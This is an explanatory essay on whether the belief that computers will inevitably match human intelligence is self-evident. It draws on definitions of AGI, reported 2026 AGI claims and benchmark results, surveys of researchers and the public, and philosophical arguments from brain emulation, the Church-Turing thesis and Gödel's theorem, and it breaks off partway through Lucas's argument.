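# The belief that computers will inevitably match human intelligence: why so many people hold it, and whether it is self-evident

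## What the belief says and what it would take to be self-evident

The belief that computers will inevitably match human intelligence is a prediction about artificial intelligence (AI), the field that builds machines to do work that people do with their minds. People who hold it expect computers to eventually do as well as humans across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Researchers call such a computer human-level AI. The industry usually calls it artificial general intelligence (AGI) and has never agreed on a test for it. Many members of the public and many people who work on AI hold the belief. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells OpenAI the chips it trains its models on, went further and announced that AGI had arrived.

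Some people who believe that computers will inevitably match human intelligence defend the prediction with evidence. Others think any sensible person can see that it is true after a moment's thought, which amounts to calling it self-evident. That is a strong claim to make about a prediction, and whether it holds up depends on what the prediction means, which is less clear than it seems.

### Four claims in one sentence

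The sentence "computers will inevitably match human intelligence" contains at least four claims, and they get stronger as they go:

- It is possible in principle. No law of nature or logic prevents a computer from matching human intelligence.
- It is achievable. People could find out how to build such a computer with the time and resources they have.
- It is expected. People will probably build it if research continues.
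- It is inevitable. It will come about whatever people choose, short of a catastrophe that ends research.

A city of a million people on Mars, for comparison, is possible in principle because no law of physics forbids one. It could still be unachievable if, for example, children cannot grow up healthy in gravity 38 percent as strong as Earth's and nobody ever finds a remedy. If somebody does find one, the city becomes achievable, but there may be no reason to expect it, because no government or company wants to pay. People still knew how to land on the Moon in 1973, but nobody did so again that century. If the money were there, ships left every two years, and most observers thought the city would stand by 2100, their expectation would be reasonable. The city would still not be inevitable, since voters could cancel the programme.

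Anything inevitable is also possible, achievable and expected, but something can be all three without being inevitable. A proof that a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does would not show that anyone will build such a computer. The computer scientist Erik Larson's book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is about the difference between "possible" and "inevitable".

Inevitability is also different from high probability. The bakery on the corner will almost certainly open tomorrow morning, but its opening is not inevitable, because the baker could stay in bed.

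### What counts as a match

"Match human intelligence" is just as vague. It leaves open whether the machine must really understand or only perform well, whether it must do most intellectual tasks or all of them, and which humans it must match.

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their performance. In his imitation game, a machine passes if people who exchange typed messages with it cannot tell it from a human. Passing looked nearly impossible for decades. In a 2025 study described in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people chatted for five minutes with both a human and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then guessed which was the human. They picked GPT-4.5 more often than not.

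The philosopher Edward Feser, in a passage that appears in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, objects that such a test cannot tell genuine intelligence from a clever simulation. It establishes what would lead us to judge a machine intelligent, but not what would make it intelligent. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a milder complaint in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to a 2026 *Nature* essay arguing that AGI is already here. They hold that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high scores on fixed tests do not establish that. Better tests could in principle answer their complaint, but no test could answer Feser's, so anyone who shares his standard has to give up test scores as evidence for the belief, however fast the scores rise.

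Definitions also differ on whether a machine must match humans at most tasks or all of them. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work, so a machine could qualify while failing at many things nobody is paid to do. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this definition into two requirements, that the system be capable across many kinds of work and that it do the work without a person directing each step. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests how well AI copes with novelty, sets a much stricter standard in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, where it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

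For its human comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the general public, not selected for puzzle skill, and took the median among those who finished each level. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Adam Khoja and colleagues instead compared models with an educated adult, scoring them out of 100 across ten mental abilities. ZDNet Korea's *GPT-5는 기억상실증 걸린 천재* ("GPT-5 is a genius with amnesia") reports that GPT-4 got 27 and GPT-5 got 57, with zero for storing new long-term memories. OpenAI has also used a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, replied "Which humans? Smarter at what?" in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*.

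### The announcements of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally thought the company had reached AGI, and closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He also said, "I do leave it up to the reader to decide" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

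Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, posted that "AGI has arrived". He didn't define AGI in the post, but R&D World reports that earlier in the year he already considered it achieved, taking it to mean an AI agent able to create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Around the same time, Brockman had put himself at "70 to 80%" of the way there.

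The AGI Society, a scholarly association that publishes a journal on the subject, examined both statements a week after the release. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) it pointed out that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. It then set Astra's published results beside the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. The main figures are these:

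| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve extremely hard mathematics problems | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks by typed commands | 57.9% |
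| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions across academic subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automate workflows with many steps | 41.4% |

Hardly anyone alive could do what Astra did on FrontierMath, so it would meet a standard based on the average person's ability at mathematics. It is hard to argue that Astra meets a standard covering all intellectual tasks, because it failed more than half of a set of office workflows. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

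Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the answer can depend on the set-up, even on a single test. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down, and it scored 62.7 percent. In the second, the software also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, and it scored 99.9 percent. One argument for using the higher score is that people playing the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize, though, believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. In the second set-up, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of levels. This is a striking result about learning in new situations, and ARC Prize called it a major milestone, but it declined to call Astra AGI because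 the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world.

Many of the older proposals go beyond anything in the table. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and would count success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. Around the same time, OpenAI presented a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to the company, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it.

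The AGI Society concluded, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, that the published evidence does not yet show that Astra is AGI. It rightly distinguished missing tests from demonstrated failures, since nobody has shown that Astra cannot do the untested things. The consultancy Forrester concluded the opposite in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It judged by whether a system can learn, collaborate and build tools, though its analysts conceded that Astra learns only within a session and collaborates unreliably. Forrester and the AGI Society therefore agree on nearly all the facts and differ over what "AGI" means. Two people who argue about whether AGI is inevitable may also be disagreeing mainly about the definition without noticing.

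### What self-evident means

People often call a claim self-evident when they are very sure of it, but philosophers use the term more narrowly. Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, held that a proposition is self-evident when the essence of its subject includes the predicate. His example is "Man is an animal," because being an animal is part of what it is to be a man. Someone who does not know what the subject is can miss such a truth, so Aquinas distinguished what is self-evident in itself from what is also self-evident to us. His test for the latter, taken from Aristotle, is that nobody can mentally admit the opposite.

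John Locke tied self-evidence to how a person comes to see that something is true. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), he held that we sometimes see immediately that two ideas agree or disagree, as when we see that white is not black. We can be just as certain that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, but we need a proof to see it.

Ginet (2010), in *Self-Evidence*, offers a modern version that works well as a test. On this account, fully understanding some propositions requires believing them. Someone who hesitates over "one plus one is two" has not fully understood the sentence, but someone who hesitates over "seventy-four times twenty-three is one thousand seven hundred and two" can understand it without having done the multiplication. Full understanding means grasping the grammar, and grasping each term well enough to tell, given the relevant facts, whether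 it applies to a case. It does not require knowing everything about the subject.

The philosopher Robert Audi thinks this asks too much. On Audi's definition, which Stratton-Lake sets out and criticises in *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding* (2016), adequately understanding a self-evident truth justifies you in believing it but does not force you to. This lets Audi say that certain moral principles are self-evident even though moral philosophers who plainly understand them reject them. In *Understanding, self-evidence, and justification* (2018), Audi adds that a self-evident proposition need not be obvious and that people can rationally dispute it. Stratton-Lake objects that "because I understand it" is an odd reason for believing anything. That reason makes sense for a sentence that is true by its meaning alone. Any other sentence needs a reason that makes its truth more likely,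 and merely understanding the sentence does not do that.

Together, these accounts give a workable test for any claim. If no one can fully understand the claim and still doubt it without being confused, it is self-evident. If someone can, it may still be self-evident in Audi's weaker sense, provided that thinking harder about the claim itself would settle the doubt. If the doubter needs information about the world, the claim is not self-evident.

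A claim can be obvious without being self-evident. Stratton-Lake's example is that there are mountains in Switzerland, which is obvious, but nobody could learn it just by understanding the sentence. Feeling certain of a claim doesn't show that it is self-evident either. It strongly seems to many people, including Stratton-Lake, that there are more whole numbers than even numbers, but there are not. Nor does widespread agreement show that a claim is self-evident. Strong evidence can make a claim practically certain, but a claim that needs evidence is not self-evident.

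### Running the test

The statement "All bachelors are unmarried" is self-evident because anyone who understands the words can see that it is true without surveying bachelors.

"The sun will rise tomorrow" is not self-evident, because someone can understand it and still wonder whether it is true. A child who knows no astronomy can do this, and so can an astronomer who imagines a collision tonight that stops the Earth turning. David Hume pointed out in 1748 that the idea of the sun not rising is intelligible and involves no contradiction. We are right to be sure of the sunrise because we have an enormous amount of evidence for it. Most of what anybody knows would also fail the test of self-evidence, so failing it doesn't make a belief unreasonable.

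Ginet's standard for understanding a term requires that you can tell whether it applies once you have the facts. In September 2026, well-informed people had the same facts about Astra and could not agree whether "AGI" applied. Until somebody settles on a definition, nobody fully understands the sentence "AGI is inevitable", so it cannot be self-evident to anyone, whether or not they doubt it.

Here, matching human intelligence means doing as well as an educated adult at every intellectual task. Of the four claims, the best candidate for being self-evident is that a computer could do this in principle. But a person who thinks that minds depend on souls, or that brains use some physical process no computer can imitate, understands this claim and doubts it. She may well be wrong, but showing that takes premises about physics and the brain, which can't be drawn from the meaning of "computer".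 The claim that people can actually build such a computer is easier to doubt, since someone can be certain that the brain is a machine and still think it too complicated for anyone to copy. Whether to expect such a computer depends on money, chips and the pace of research, none of which a person learns by understanding the claim. And someone who is quite sure that it is coming can still doubt that it is inevitable, because she thinks governments could stop it.

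Even if Brockman and Huang were right that Astra is AGI, the belief would not be self-evident. AGI would then be possible and achievable, beyond argument, but we would know this from test results and from watching Astra work, just as we know from evidence that there are mountains in Switzerland.

There is one way to make the belief self-evident, and people use it without noticing. They say that computers will match human intelligence if research continues, but take "continues" to mean "continues until it happens". The claim is then undeniable because it no longer predicts anything.

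### Inevitable by when?

Most statements of the belief give no date, which makes them nearly impossible to refute. If there is no human-level AI in 2050, a believer can say that it will come later, and can say so again in 2150. Only a proof that human-level AI is impossible would refute the belief.

The undated version is also less safe than it sounds. If every year brings a 1 percent chance of success, whatever happened before, the chance of no success after *n* years is 0.99 to the power *n*. That is about 37 percent after one century and under 1 percent after five, so success is practically certain in the long run. But this assumes that the yearly chance never shrinks, and it might shrink because funding dries up, good ideas run out, or a ban takes hold. If the chance is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the chance of no success is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16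 and so on, which never falls below one half. Even with unlimited time, the chance of success would be only one half. The principle that anything possible happens eventually is therefore not self-evident either, and in a case like this it is false.

Leaving AGI undefined also protects the prediction, because a believer can announce at any moment that it has come true. In *The Myth of AGI*, published a year before Astra, Hanna and Bender (2025) complained that technology executives describe AGI as inevitable while the term lacks any precise meaning.

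An undated prediction can still be true, and even well supported. Astronomers are right that the sun will one day exhaust its hydrogen, and they have a detailed account of how it burns to support the claim. Believers in inevitable AGI would need a comparable account of a process that depends on human decisions. They could also name a year, as Fernando Borretti suggests in *On Inevitability* (2026). Khoja has done so. According to ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("AGI is coming in 2028"), he put the chance of a model scoring at least 95 on his team's scale at 50 percent by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2030. If 2031 begins without such a model, something he gave a 20 percent chance will have happened, and that will count against his forecast.

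## How many people hold the belief

About half of the AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2024 agreed that AGI is inevitable. In March 2025, six in ten Americans told YouGov that AI was likely to become more intelligent than people or already had. These two figures come closest to measuring the belief, but they are not firm evidence that it is the majority view. A small change of wording can shift predicted dates by decades or produce majorities for opposite predictions, and most researchers invited to take part in surveys never reply.

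### What researchers said about inevitability

For a 2024 survey, a team at University College London e-mailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a public archive. The team collected responses between June 20 and July 22 and analysed 4,260 of them (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). One item was the statement "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable". Of those who answered, 51 percent agreed or strongly agreed, 24 percent disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 25 percent chose neither.

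Most surveys of researchers ask when human-level AI will arrive. This team asked whether it is inevitable, so its result is the most direct evidence on the belief. But the team deliberately left AGI undefined and warns that the answers depend on what each respondent had in mind, so two researchers who expect the same machines could have answered differently. Respondents also couldn't give a probability, so a researcher who puts the chance of AGI at 95 percent probably ticked "agree".

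Tech Brew (2025) worded the claim differently from the paper, reporting that 51 percent thought AI research "will inevitably lead to" AGI. That version is weaker because it leaves open whether the research will continue. The paper's wording is safer to rely on because the paper prints it in quotation marks.

Researchers who call AGI inevitable are much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. But only 29 percent of all respondents wanted that speed, according to Tech Brew, so at least two in five of the believers did not. When asked what worried them most, 5 percent of the believers named existential risk or alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), compared with 1 percent of those who think AGI is not inevitable. Hype was the top worry for 2 percent of the believers and 10 percent of the doubters.

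O'Donovan and colleagues report that, in a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, 76 percent of the 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was only about that method, so the result doesn't show that they reject the belief. Someone who is sure that bigger versions of today's systems will fall short can be equally sure that somebody will think of something better. The AAAI published the survey in early 2025, about a year and a half before GPT-6 Astra, so it is a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

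### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The best-known survey of AI researchers shows how much the wording of the question matters. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading venues. They asked one group when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The pooled answers of 1,714 people gave a 10 percent chance of this by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

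Researchers asked 774 people when all occupations would be "fully automatable", meaning that machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents' forecasts put the chance of this at 50 percent by 2116.

These answers are inconsistent. A job consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task they can do every job. The 2116 date for all jobs should therefore be no later than the 2047 date for all tasks, but it is 69 years later. The gap was also more than sixty years in the team's 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is not a fluke of one sample.

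Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The people asked about jobs first had to predict the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about specific jobs first may well have made them more reluctant to accept that the rest would be automated.

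*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND, gives a different explanation, that the date for jobs is later because it depends on economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain the gap, but the question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

The answers also depended on how the question was asked. The team asked a random half of its respondents for the chance of success within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. It asked the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. For "every task", the first group put the 50 percent point 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. The widely cited 2047 estimate combines the two groups' answers. Researchers with a firm view would give the same answer to either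 question, so many of these researchers cannot have had one.

The dates are now mainly of historical interest. The respondents expected solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, to be among the few tasks that would take longest. OpenAI presented a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, within three years. The estimates were already falling fast when the team collected them. Respondents to its 2022 survey had given a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2060. Forecasters using other methods have since moved their estimates to the 2030s or earlier.

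### Earlier surveys and the people who answer

In an early survey at a 2009 conference on AGI, answers from 21 participants implied even odds that a machine would do Nobel-level research by 2045. At another conference in 2011, the median date that 35 respondents gave for human-level machine intelligence was 2050. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report both figures in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, which asked about machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median respondent gave even odds of such machines by 2040.

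Their result depended on who replied. They approached about 550 people in four groups and got 170 responses. The response rate was 65 percent among participants in two Oxford conferences, on AGI and on its impacts, 29 percent among the hundred most cited AI researchers, and 10 percent among members of the Greek AI association. The AGI participants, who believed the field should return to general intelligence, therefore supplied 72 of the 170 responses. Their median estimate was 2040, the same as the overall median. The medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050, so without the AGI participants the overall median would have been about a decade later.

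Respondents could also answer "never", but only 4 percent said that the chance would never reach 50 percent, and 16.5 percent that it would never reach 90 percent. This suggests that nearly all of them expected such machines eventually, but on an earlier question about which research approaches would contribute most, almost 18 percent ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Some people must have ticked that box and then given a year by which they expected even odds of success. Wording probably also explains much of the contrast with a vote at a 2006 conference, where 41 percent of 123 participants said that machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, which is harder than doing most jobs.

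The newer surveys are much bigger but have the same problem. The London team's 4,260 usable responses came from about 4 percent of the people it invited. More than three quarters of its respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the questionnaire was only in English. The team assumes some self-selection. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, received an invitation to the survey by Grace and colleagues but didn't take part. She said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys are more likely to attract people with less e-mail to deal with or people "keen to have their voices heard".

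Grace and colleagues did check for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the traits they could look up, but they could not look up the opinions of people who never replied. It isn't obvious which direction the error would go, because people excited about AGI and people sick of hearing about it both have a reason to answer a survey about it.

### What the public says

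YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a poll of 1,132 adult US citizens, taken on March 5–7, 2025. The pollsters asked how likely it was that AI "will eventually become more intelligent than people". Thirteen percent said AI already was, 25 percent called it very likely and 22 percent somewhat likely, a total of 60 percent. Another 24 percent thought it not very likely or not likely at all, and 17 percent weren't sure.

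Seven months later the same firm, polling for Yahoo, asked 1,770 US adults how likely several predictions were to come true "at some point in the future". Yahoo/YouGov (2025) lists these two among them:

- "AI will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence": 61 percent likely.
- "AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can": 64 percent likely.

Since 61% and 64% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of the respondents must have called both predictions likely. Both could come true if AI matched people at everything and then stopped improving, but hardly anyone can have had that in mind, since pocket calculators already surpass us at arithmetic. Perhaps people who thought the odds were about even called each prediction "somewhat likely". That was by far the most common answer to both questions, and the pollsters offered no "not sure" option.

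Agreement bias, the tendency to go along with whatever statement a pollster puts forward, probably played a part too. It is strongest in people who have no settled view. Majorities also called the poll's three other predictions likely: that AI will help cure cancer and stop climate change, that it will escape human control, and that it will destroy humanity. The same bias may have inflated the London team's 51 percent, since the researchers it surveyed were also responding to a ready-made statement. One could test this by showing half the sample the statement "AGI is not inevitable" and checking whether the share who disagree with it matches the share of the other half who agree with the original.

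People become more cautious when pollsters ask about particular kinds of work. For YouGov's *AI* (2026), the firm asked 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2, 2026 to compare AI with people who do various things professionally, now and a decade from now. The table gives the share who rated AI at least equal to the professionals on eight of the 22 abilities:

| Ability | Now | In ten years |
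|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 67% | 64% |
| Creating software | 54% | 55% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 43% | 49% |
| Conducting scientific research | 43% | 47% |
| Driving cars | 30% | 42% |
| Performing surgery | 27% | 34% |
| Judging court cases | 20% | 26% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 22% | 25% |

Only a quarter of respondents expected AI to match professionals at ethical decisions by 2036, so no more than about a quarter of Americans can expect it to match professionals at everything by then. In October, 64 percent had called it likely that AI will do any intellectual task, but that question set no deadline and asked about "a human", who may be easier to match than a judge. The answers about 2036 are also very close to the answers about the present. Most people who doubt that AI can do a job today also doubt that it will in 2036.

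Even when polls ask about AI's present abilities, the answers depend on whom AI is compared with. In a poll that ended on June 1, 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 17 percent of Americans thought AI's thinking and reasoning better than humans', 21 percent about the same and 43 percent worse. Seven weeks later YouGov asked 1,110 people whether AI thinks better or worse than "the average person", and 33 percent said better, 25 percent about the same and 29 percent worse. AI had not improved enough in seven weeks to explain the change. Respondents presumably took "humans" to mean people at their best and "the average person" to mean someone like a neighbour. When the July poll named individuals, 52 percent thought AI better at thinking than Donald Trump and 51 percent thought it better than Joe Biden, though these answers surely reflect in part what respondents thought of the two men.

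Younger adults rate AI's present abilities more highly. In the June poll, 48 percent of those under 45 thought AI could reason at least as well as humans, against 31 percent of those 45 and over. Age matters less for predictions. In March 2025, 60 percent of people aged 18 to 29 and 56 percent of those 65 and over thought AI already was, or would probably become, more intelligent than people. Older respondents were more likely to say they weren't sure, and the share who thought it unlikely was, if anything, slightly higher among the youngest.

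In YouGov's July 2026 survey, people who use AI a lot were more likely than people who rarely or never use it to rate it above humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creativity. Using AI may have raised their opinion of it, or people who already thought highly of it may use it more. Heavy users may also be over-represented, since YouGov draws its respondents from people who have signed up to take surveys online. The firm weights its results by characteristics such as age, education and past vote, but that does not fully correct for differences in comfort with computers.

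It is hard to say whether more people are coming to hold the belief. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare. Gallup (2026) found that help with homework was the only area where the share of Americans who think AI outperforms people had grown, from 26 to 29 percent, and that young adults in particular had become more sceptical of AI. Rapid technical progress has therefore not automatically raised people's opinion of AI. These polls are all American, and opinion elsewhere may differ.

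### Which of the four claims people accept

Pollsters rarely ask whether human-level AI is possible in principle, but few people reject it outright. In October 2025, 10 percent of Americans thought it "not likely at all" that AI would ever be able to do every intellectual task a human can, and 4 percent of respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey said the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50 percent. Most of the others must think it possible, and presumably achievable.

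The claim that human-level AI is to be expected also has majority support, though much of the public's support is tentative. In October 2025, 64 percent called it likely, including 42 percent who said only "somewhat" likely. The evidence for researchers is firmer but conditional, because Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without disruption, as did Grace and colleagues in their question about tasks.

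Because of that assumption, neither survey can measure belief in inevitability, which is partly a belief that nothing could prevent the outcome. The October poll does at least give an upper limit for the public. Anyone who thought it inevitable that AI would match people at every intellectual task should have called it "very likely", and 22 percent did. Some of them will have meant only that it was very likely, so the belief that computers will inevitably match human intelligence is probably a minority view among Americans. The 51 percent among AI researchers is the only sign of a majority for it in these surveys.

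Even that majority may be smaller than it looks, because the London team did not ask respondents whether governments could prevent AGI if they wanted to. A researcher who called AGI inevitable but thought governments could prevent it would have meant only that she expects it.

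## The argument that the brain shows it can be done

Few people deny that human-level AI is possible in principle. When someone does, the usual answer is to point to the brain, a kilogram and a half of matter that already does everything human intelligence can do. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human intelligence is the work of the brain.
2. The brain is a physical system.
3. A computer can simulate any physical system.
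4. Therefore a computer can do what the brain does.

Physicalism is the view that everything about the mind depends on physical processes. Physicalists will agree that the brain is physical and that it produces intelligence, perhaps together with the rest of the body. Some people who reject physicalism agree too. A philosopher can believe that the feeling of toothache is something more than the activity of neurons, and still believe that neurons fully explain how she plans a holiday. The premise about simulation is a separate claim about physics and computers, and a physicalist can deny it without contradiction.

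### Chalmers's emulation argument

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers gave a careful version of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He called it the emulation argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate it.
3. If they do, there will be AI.
4. So there will be AI before long, unless a "defeater" prevents it.

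Chalmers gives several of these words special meanings. A machine is a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ in the body appears to be one. To emulate a brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "AI" means something at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops people from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research.

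By Chalmers's argument, human-level AI is achievable if people will be able to emulate the brain within centuries, and we should expect it if only a defeater could then prevent it. He does not conclude that it is inevitable, because he counts a decision not to build it as a defeater. He was also not especially confident about the date, and put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half.

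Chalmers defends the claim that people will be able to emulate the brain partly by pointing to the progress of science. That argument is about what people can find out, and so is his companion argument that people should be able to produce intelligence because evolution did. He also relies on the idea that a computer can simulate the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and so can simulate any machine made of them. If that is true, human-level AI is possible in principle even if people never learn enough about the brain to build it.

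### From rote sums to physics

People often back up the premise about simulation with the Church-Turing thesis, and some treat it as a mathematical proof that the mind is a computer. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci objected in a 2013 blog post that the thesis doesn't prove this. He is right, because the thesis is only about what a human clerk can calculate by following fixed rules, which may not be everything a mind does.

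In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Alan Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently asked which calculations such a person could do by rote, with unlimited time, paper and pencils. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method counts only if it has a finite number of exact instructions, produces the result in a finite number of steps and requires no insight or ingenuity. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, and argued that such machines could do any calculation a person could do by rote. He also showed that one of them, the universal Turing machine, can imitate any other if that machine's instructions are on its tape. A modern computer does roughly the same when it runs a program. Church had defined the calculations a person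 could do by rote quite differently, and Turing proved that the two definitions cover exactly the same calculations.

Logicians accept the thesis partly because of this agreement and partly because nobody has found a counterexample in ninety years. Turing did not think anyone could prove it, and described a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition".

Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't show that a computer could do everything the brain does. It covers only work that a clerk could do by rote, without insight, and insight is what sceptics think computers lack. Applying the thesis to the brain means assuming that everything the brain does is work of this kind, which sceptics deny.

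The British physicist David Deutsch proposed a much stronger principle in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). It holds that one universal computer, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch counts a simulation as perfect if the computer and the real system, given the same inputs, produce outputs that no experiment could tell apart. If the principle is true, such a computer could perfectly simulate a brain.

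Deutsch pointed out that Turing's machine could not do this in a world that obeyed classical physics. A classical object has a continuous range of possible states, like a pointer that can stop anywhere on a dial, and there are more such states than there are finite strings of symbols to write on a tape. He therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could do what Turing's machine could not. Later writers often use a looser version of what people now call the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, in which a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as you like.

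An approximate simulation is enough for the argument about the brain, because to match human intelligence the simulation only has to think as well as the original. A simulated brain would soon diverge from the brain it copied, just as a weather forecast diverges from the weather. But a simulation that can't predict the actual weather a month ahead can still produce realistic weather.

### Souls and living bodies

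Dualists believe that the mind is not physical. René Descartes, the seventeenth-century French philosopher, also thought that the mind acts on the brain, so that when someone decides to raise an arm, a non-physical event makes the nerves fire. If he was right, a simulation of the brain's physics would leave out what makes people intelligent.

Everyday evidence counts against the dualist, since a stroke can take away a person's speech and a general anaesthetic can stop thought altogether. The dualist can reply that a broken radio stops playing music even though the orchestra is somewhere else. But if the brain were receiving instructions from a non-physical mind, some of its neurons would have to fire without a physical cause, and neuroscientists have no confirmed case of that. This isn't conclusive, because a brain has tens of billions of neurons and nobody has come close to checking them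 all.

Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for the kind that would defeat the argument. On that kind of dualism, non-physical processes play a substantial part in what the brain does and nobody could emulate or recreate them. A dualist who thinks consciousness accompanies the brain's activity without affecting it should expect a simulated brain to behave just like a real one. Chalmers still didn't think the matter "entirely settled", given how little anyone knew about the brain and consciousness.

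Other people accept that intelligence is physical but think it needs a living body. Some of them mean that thinking depends on hormones, hunger, hands and a world to use them in. That may well be true of human thinking, but a body is a physical system too, so if a computer can simulate any physical system, it can simulate the body and some surroundings. A computer can also control a robot. Some intellectual work evidently needs no body, since GPT-6 Astra has none and solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier.

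Others mean that only living things can be intelligent, whatever a machine may do. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) attributes this view to the philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn, and points out that it makes "artificial intelligence" a misnomer by definition. No test could refute the view, because a machine that did everything a person does would still not be alive. The view therefore gives no reason to doubt that a machine could do everything a person does.

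### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A more ingenious objection comes from mathematical logic. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem Kurt Gödel had published thirty years earlier shows that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. His argument goes like this:

1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and a finite number of types of operation. If it produces statements about arithmetic, somebody could write down the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. The statements it can produce are then the theorems of a formal system, F.
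2. Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system that can do simple arithmetic, a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence".
3. Suppose F proves G. Then F can also verify that this proof exists, which contradicts G. So if F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, it cannot prove G.
4. But G means precisely that F cannot prove it, so G is true.
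5. The machine can never produce G, yet a person who follows this reasoning can see that G is true. So the person's mind is not that machine.
6. The same reasoning works against any other machine, so the mind is not a machine at all.

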